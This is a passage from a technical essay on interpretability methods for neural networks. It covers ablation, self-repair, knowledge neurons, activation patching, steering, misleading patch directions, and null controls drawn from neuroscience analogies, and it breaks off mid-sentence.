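Random components may also have smaller outputs than the chosen ones, as Hanna and colleagues objected in the case of the "language network". *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a stricter control for an image model. The control keeps the size and position of the disturbance and removes only its relation to what the block computed.

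### Supplying what others need

Some components matter because others depend on them. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself. Even if the model adds numbers badly without this head, the head is very unlikely to be doing the addition, because it barely attends to the numbers. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work, such as putting tokens into a usable form, but they did not test this.

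A useful check is to measure both a component's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers react. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, had large total effects but almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers that prepare information for later ones. An ablation score measures only the total effect, so researchers cannot use it alone to distinguish these layers from those that add directly to the answer's logit.

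### Two components and two tasks

Testing a second component on a second task can rule out some of these explanations. In an invented example, a model is 95% accurate at both completing names and adding numbers. Researchers ablate component A, restore it, and then ablate component B.

| Invented outcome | Component removed | Loss on names (points) | Loss on sums (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | A | 40 | 3 |
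| Crossed | B | 4 | 35 |
| Parallel | A | 5 | 30 |
| Parallel | B | 12 | 55 |

In the parallel outcome, removing A hurts sums six times as much as names. Removing B has the same lopsided effect and does more damage on both tasks. The simplest explanation is that sums are easier to disrupt than names. Someone who tested only A might miss this and call it an "addition component". A and B may still have separate roles, but these numbers are not evidence that they do.

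A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain the crossed outcome. Suppose each ablation did only general damage, and more damage lowered both scores further. Removing A lowers the names score more than removing B does, so it must do more damage. It should then lower the sums score at least as much as removing B does, but it lowers that score by only 3 points, compared with 35 for B. The two components must therefore contribute to the tasks in different ways.

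If removing component A impairs a network's performance on names but not sums, and removing component B has the opposite effect, the result is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. It suggests that the components have different roles but doesn't reveal what those roles are. Component A might copy names, or it might only detect capital letters, which help with names but not with sums. Testing it on lowercase names would help distinguish these explanations.

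Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into shared and exclusive components. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is good evidence of some specialisation, although removing components used only for addition would not have affected the other tasks.

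### Losses that the model makes good

An ablation can also make a component look unimportant when it contributes a lot to the intact model. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same work, removing either one has a small effect but removing both has a large one. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change what they do after the ablation, as the Backup Name Movers did in GPT-2 Small.

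McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of this ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

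Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. But Chinchilla 7B also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads, mostly in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly. For the same head, the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another.

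Some of this repair comes from rescaling. Before unembedding, a transformer rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit was 15 and the rescaling adds 2%. That gain of 0.3 accounts for all the repair in the example above, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. With zero ablation, the rescaling can outweigh the loss. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

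Some of the apparent compensation for a removed component comes from later components that oppose it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. This looks as if the later component added 0.7*x* to make up for the loss. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word that the model already predicts, is one example of such opposition.

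Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition of this kind is the general explanation. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened this signal in steps. A strength λ of 1 is normal, at 0 the signal no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. At each step they measured how much another direction contributes to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

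contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. A component that switched on only after a loss would show a flat stretch and then a rise. Of 81 directions that the signal can reach, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range. For 52 of the 68 the slope was negative, which means that they pull against the signal in the intact model too. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

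This is the best account so far of why components seem to compensate, but it covers only one kind of judgement, read at one token, and only directions chosen for their link to words about truth and falsity. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide broader evidence that opposition is normal. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. GPT-2 is not among the five, so this cannot explain the backup heads first found in that model.

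The name "Backup Name Mover" now looks doubtful as a description of what these heads do. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names in ordinary text when no component has been removed.

The amount of hidden damage also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences from six Pythia models. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the small model did not need these heads and the large one did, although the heads had contributed equally to both.

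### Knowledge neurons

Ablation results played a large part in making the name "knowledge neuron" popular. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from the hypothesis that BERT's feed-forward layers store facts, and looked for the neurons that express each one. For a fact such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland", they took several differently worded prompts with "Dublin" left out and scored every feed-forward neuron on each prompt:

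score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation and P(v) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has the value v. The formula raises the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the changes in probability. The sum equals P(w) − P(0), which is the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore chose neurons by the estimated effect of zero ablation.

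For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then narrowed these to the neurons shared by more than 70% of the prompts. The second step was meant to discard neurons that respond to grammar or wording, which should differ from prompt to prompt. But all the prompts for a fact have the same answer, so a neuron that only makes the word "Dublin" more likely could also pass. They then adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the procedure itself explains why a fact seems to depend on so few neurons.

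Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43. Zeroing neurons chosen for high activation lowered it by only 1.5%. Much of this contrast is unsurprising, because only the first group had been chosen for the effect of zeroing. Two other results are more informative. Doubling the first group's activations raised the probability by 31%. On new sentences from the web, that group's average activation was 0.485 when the original sentence contained both halves of the fact, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin" (which was then hidden), and 0.019 when it contained only the first half.

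In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural words and another for the singular ones. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

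A procedure that always returns a few influential neurons will make any two tasks look alike, so the similarity between the results for grammar and facts is not enough to show that one mechanism handles both, as Niu and colleagues suggest it may. The result does show that when the procedure selects a neuron, this is not evidence for calling it a "knowledge" neuron in particular.

Niu and colleagues also zeroed the plural neuron. Plural words such as "both" and "several" became less probable, although the search that found the neuron had not used them. So did "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. The neuron seems to track which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Zeroing the neurons shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues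 cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed the answer as intended in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They conclude that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model".

The ablation results support the claim that these neurons make certain answers more probable in certain contexts. Their causal role is partial, but no single Name Mover completes a sentence alone either, and a shift of 29% is large for about four neurons out of nearly 37,000. The plural neuron's effect on words outside the search also suggests that it does something systematic. The term "knowledge neuron" implies the stronger claim that the neurons store the fact. The ablation results don't establish this, because a neuron that only promotes the word "Dublin" after prompts about Ireland's capital could produce the same results.

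## What patching, steering and transfer show

Replacing a component's activation with one from another prompt is a stricter test of what information the component carries than ablating it, because researchers can predict a particular new answer. With ablation, they can usually predict only that the answer will get worse.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use these prompts to explain activation patching:

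1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record its normal answer.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one and let the later layers react.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers repeat this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for the technique, so studies that seem to use different methods may be using the same one.

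A successful patch supports a claim about an intervention's effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusals to illustrate the limits of this evidence. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses requests, one may conclude that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

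The patch also doesn't show whether the activation carries the identity of the tower, the city it stands in, or only a push towards the word "Paris". Patching the same activation into "The Colosseum was completed in the year" would help distinguish these possibilities. The answer should move towards 1889 if the activation carries the tower's identity, but not if it carries only "Paris".

### Patching one direction, and steering

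A component's activation usually carries several things at once, so researchers often patch only one direction. Let *a* be the stored activation, *b* the current one, and *v* a direction of length one. The patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b) v

Patching along a direction *v* gives activation *b* the value that activation *a* has along *v* and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. Researchers can pick *v* by hand or find it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS adjusts the direction step by step until patching along it changes the output as desired, so researchers have to test the direction on new prompts.

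In steering, researchers add α·v to the activation, where *v* is often the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts and α sets the strength. The size of a patch comes from the model's activity on another prompt, but the experimenter chooses α, often picking the value that gives the strongest effect. A steering result therefore supports a claim about the effect of adding *v* only at the chosen strength.

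### Activations outside the normal range

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. This matters less than the size of the shift. Prompts are made of discrete tokens and activations vary continuously, so even a point right beside a natural activation is probably unreachable by any prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a large shift makes later layers process activations unlike any in training, which may explain incoherent output.

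Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large effective steering can be. They used function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "dog → perro, cat → gato". They shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", and tested whether adding the vector restored the task. The tasks were English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model.

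The reference was the effect of replacing the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. Steering achieved 82% of this effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but the steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts. Steering with vectors of the typical length did almost nothing, and replacing the activation at only one layer achieved less than 2% of the reference effect.

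The failed transplant rules out the simple explanation that steering works by recreating the natural activation at that layer. The natural activation may still matter, because later layers could still read the shuffled examples elsewhere in the prompt. Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering was strong, so their result does not show how often steering works where a transplant fails. The effect in Llama was not just due to the length of the added vector, since Llama responded selectively to the direction for its task. Qwen, however, responded to several other directions of the same length, which makes a name like "past-tense direction" harder to defend.

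Shih and colleagues also give an example of an edit that supports a role claim. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the part of the state that depended on the order of the moves, editing the model's activations but not the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, whereas an edit that merely favoured one answer would have favoured it whatever move came next.

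"State register" is a fair name for the edited directions. A function vector for the first version of the task produced the intended next state almost as often as the edits did, in 64% of cases, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in those directions. The vector may still influence the register through later layers, but its success alone would not have revealed the register.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

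Even a patch of natural size can mislead if it changes only one direction. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so its direction is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so its direction is *dormant*. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

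Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) for input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for input 1. They differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads that difference over both units. The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The patch changes the answer exactly as if it had replaced the signal, although h₃ stays the same. An experimenter who saw only the output might name the patched direction "the input direction".

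This can easily happen in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 Small, each one turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the IOI circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads signal the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to search for a direction that carries the name's position, both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between sentences in which the two names had swapped places and measured how much the difference between the right and wrong names' logits fell.

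| What they patched | Fall in the gap | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the Name Movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

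Patching the MLP direction closed almost half the gap, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly widened it. The MLP direction also lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. In the same test, the residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect without the part that the Name Movers cannot read. It was also very similar to the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-Inhibition Heads write to it. These results give good support for calling the residual-stream direction a "name-position direction".

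Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. One reason is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which removes any mechanism the MLP learned in training. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, and recommend patching in the residual stream, where all the information at a position has to pass.

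### The reply, and how common the problem is

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on the output of later weights, so even a correct direction will often have a disconnected part.

They apply the check to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier in the toy network. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The check therefore rejects a direction that it should accept.

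That number depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, it moves the output to 5. The remainder of the misleading direction does the same, because the two remainders point the same way. The network has one output, so it responds to only one direction, and the check cannot identify the true carrier with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues base their case on GPT-2 and acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

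Wu and colleagues find the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP patch switched only 4.2% of the answers. They also distrust the gap as a measure, because it would fall by about 50% if a probability changed from 0.505 to 0.5025. This second objection has little force here, since the patch reduced the right name's advantage, on average, from roughly 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Several components often share a signal, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

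Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others, so it may just promote one answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the best direction gave the expected answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Despite their dispute, neither they nor Makelov and colleagues would call the MLP direction a "name-position direction". Wu and colleagues think the search found nothing relevant there, while Makelov and colleagues think it found a pathway that the model does not normally use.

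*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution, which is sometimes harmless but can also activate hidden circuits. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, write that patching studies depend on assumptions they seldom state, including the absence of dormant parallel circuits.

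In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal answers. When they ran DAS on a task with "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways that worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range. A search that rewards only the right output will evidently use such a pathway if one exists. Checking how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did not help. On this task, the simplest distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes.

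Liu and Chen then looked at the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one agreement task when they patched the final token and barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These results support Makelov and colleagues on the risk and Wu and colleagues on how rare the problem may be in ordinary use. The evidence is inconclusive because the check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen treat the Qwen cases as candidates for closer study.

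### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on factual knowledge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They located facts with a form of causal tracing. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the run without noise into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used this method in 2022 to choose layers for ROME, an editing technique that changes one MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer.

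If tracing finds where a fact is stored, ROME should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with the success of ROME's edits for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

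The correlation may be weak partly because the edits rarely failed. ROME achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible change at every layer tested except the last. But this makes the problem for localisation worse, because if an edit works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is hardly evidence that the fact is stored there.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, and used three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They do not dismiss tracing, which shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs rather than where a change in the weights can override it.

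The dormant directions offer a more specific explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore create a route to the new answer in a layer that did not store the old one.

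Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best edit at each location. In their example, the evidence for one location looked strong, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the behaviour. These results also weaken Dai and colleagues' case for "knowledge neurons", which was based partly on amplifying those neurons.

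### Four tests of an attention head's role

If a head carries a computation such as addition, moving its activation to a prompt that asks for subtraction might make the model add instead. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that look promising on three weaker tests also pass this one. He used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five families of short questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, order of dates, and clock times. The four tests were:

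1. *Necessity*: does removing the head damage one family of questions more than the others?
2. *Decodability*: can a simple classifier identify the family or the requested operation from the head's activation?
3. *Same-prompt repair*: after removing the head, how much of the damage disappears when its original activation is restored at the prompt's tokens, or at the answer's?
4. *Cross-prompt transfer*: does an activation from a prompt that asks for one operation make the model perform it on a prompt that asks for another?

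The fourth test needs controls, because an activation from another prompt also carries information about that prompt's numbers, wording and answer. Quirke therefore moved activations between prompts with the same computation but different wording or context, and between prompts with the same answer but different computations. He also required the model's preferred answer to change, not just a small shift in probability.

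His results on clock-time questions in Qwen show why. Removing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875, so its probability typically fell to about 15% of normal. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486. For the leading head, 0.0 (layer 0, head 0), restoring the original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. A researcher with these results might well suppose that the head signals to later layers which operation to perform.

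Quirke then moved the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. As a control, he moved an activation between prompts that asked for the same computation, and the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Wrong answers in a similar format also became more probable. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, but without the control the result would have looked like a transfer of addition. This is perhaps unsurprising for a first-layer head, whose input is only the tokens and their positions.

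Other heads that passed the repair test did no better.

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
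| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved about as much) |

The weaker tests also have problems. Classifiers identified the question family from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but classifiers using random heads from the same layers did at least as well. In Qwen, removing head 23.12 damaged arithmetic, and restoring it at the answer repaired all the damage. But when Quirke let the model write out its answers, removing the head damaged another family, mostly clock times, about as much as arithmetic. Clock times also involve arithmetic, so the name "arithmetic head" may be partly right, but the head seems to support the answer more than it selects an operation.

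Negative results like these mean little unless the method can detect a transferable state when there is one. In the first of two positive controls, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen on prompts that left the task open, and success on a comparison task rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, which is closer to the test he had applied to the heads.

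For the second, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. One of the three networks developed a compact state for the operation, and changing that state made the network switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random change of the same size. In the other two, any such state was too weak for the test to be informative. The method can therefore detect an overriding state, but he showed this only in the residual stream of one small network, not for attention heads in a large model.

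The study has other gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, with 25 questions per family, and did not report complete error margins. He tested attention heads, so an operation could still be carried out in MLPs or in larger groups of components. In a later experiment on Qwen, he used a residual-stream vector that distinguishes (a + b) × c from (a − b) × c. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts in either direction, although in one direction it barely affected the output.

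A head that fails the transfer test may still have a role. It might perform one step of addition without carrying the instruction to add, or its signal might be too weak to outweigh the heads that Quirke left unpatched. But the results do count against naming a head for an operation just because it passes the first three tests. A head that only tracks what the prompt contains could pass all three.

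### Causal heads and format-independent heads

A head may also strongly affect a task without representing the concept in a general way. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two ways of choosing heads for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. They presented each relation in three formats: English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions.

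They first ranked heads by activation patching. For instance, they took a head's average activation on prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and inserted it into a scrambled prompt like "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". The more this raised the probability of "dirty", the higher the head ranked. For the second ranking, they compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and looked for heads that produced similar outputs for prompts with the same relation, even when the formats differed.

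| Model | Heads in both top 5s | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two sets of leading heads barely overlap. For the two smaller models, the overlap in the top 100 is about three times what chance would produce, so the rankings are related. But few heads have a measurable effect in the patching test, so the top of that list matters most. Opiełka and colleagues found the same causal heads when they patched from one format into another, so the separation is not just a result of patching between prompts in the same format.

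They then summed the outputs of each set of heads and used the sums for steering. One prompt mixed examples of antonyms and French translations and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally gave a French translation, and its probability for the antonym "sweet" was 2%. They tried to steer the model towards the antonym.

The vector from the causal heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was built from English examples. When it was built from French examples, it mainly promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and when it was built from multiple-choice questions, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. These heads carry the format of the examples as well as the relation. The vector from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with English examples, 54 with French examples and 35 with multiple-choice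 questions.

The format-independent heads therefore have a better claim to the name "antonym heads" if the name describes what they represent. But across the tasks, their vectors usually had smaller effects than the causal heads' vectors when the formats matched, and very little effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues also chose the best steering strength for each model, so these results do not show how much the model normally relies on these heads. If patching a head restores antonyms, a researcher can justifiably call it an "antonym head" as a claim about its effect on prompts in the tested format. A separate test is needed to show whether the head represents the relation itself.

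## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Nobody knows for certain what any attention head in GPT-2 or Llama does. When two tests of a head disagree, as they did for the clock-time heads in Qwen, researchers have no known answer to check them against, and a method could produce wrong names for years without anyone noticing. To measure how often a method goes wrong, researchers need a system for which they already know the answer. They can use one in which they know what every part does and count how many parts the method gets right, or one in which they know there is nothing to find and count how often the method finds something anyway.

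### A "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

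Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 mattered to only one or two games. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is a "Donkey Kong transistor", and it forms a double dissociation with a transistor that only Space Invaders needs.

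Engineers know these names are wrong because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording call their finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would hold for other games.

Recording the chip's activity misled them too. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike" and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and researchers would probably have given a name to a visual neuron with such tuning. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Other methods did somewhat better. A statistical analysis of whether activity in one region predicts activity in another correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed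 the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording list many reasons not to generalise from a processor to a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale, and most organisms can lose a neuron without harm. The games were also poor tasks, because each used many of the chip's functions at once. They think the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

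A more important difference for language models is that training adjusts a network's own weights to its tasks, so a head could be specialised for names. The code that distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is stored outside the processor, so no transistor could have been specialised for either game. The study is therefore not evidence that "Name Mover" is a wrong name. But it is another case, like Plaut's small network, in which damage selectively impaired a task that no part of the system was dedicated to.

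### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity was significantly related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025; ICML 2026) uses the case to introduce a similar problem in AI.

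The salmon result came from uncorrected multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the software tests each one separately. If there are 50,000 volumes and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass even in a brain with no activity. The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the total risk at 5%, each volume's chance of passing by luck can be no more than one in a million.

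This mistake is different from reverse inference. The salmon's "activity" was noise, and it disappears after a correction for the number of tests. The iPhone users' insular cortex was presumably active, and the error was concluding that they were in love, which no such correction would have prevented. Interpretability researchers can make both mistakes. Someone who searches 34 million features for one related to deception, with a one-in-a-million threshold for each, should expect about 34 to pass by luck.

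### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the salmon result in BERT. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

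Some of the correlations may be false positives, like those in the dead salmon fMRI study, since one in twenty unrelated directions passes the usual 0.05 threshold. The probe's success is probably not luck, because it was tested on sentences outside its training set. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so their average retains some trace of whether a review contained "wonderful" or "dull". Sentiment can therefore be read from the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment and to name a "sentiment direction" on that basis.

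Comparing the probe with random guessing cannot reveal this mistake, so Méloux and colleagues compare it with probes on random networks. They apply the same method to *B* copies of the network with random weights and calculate

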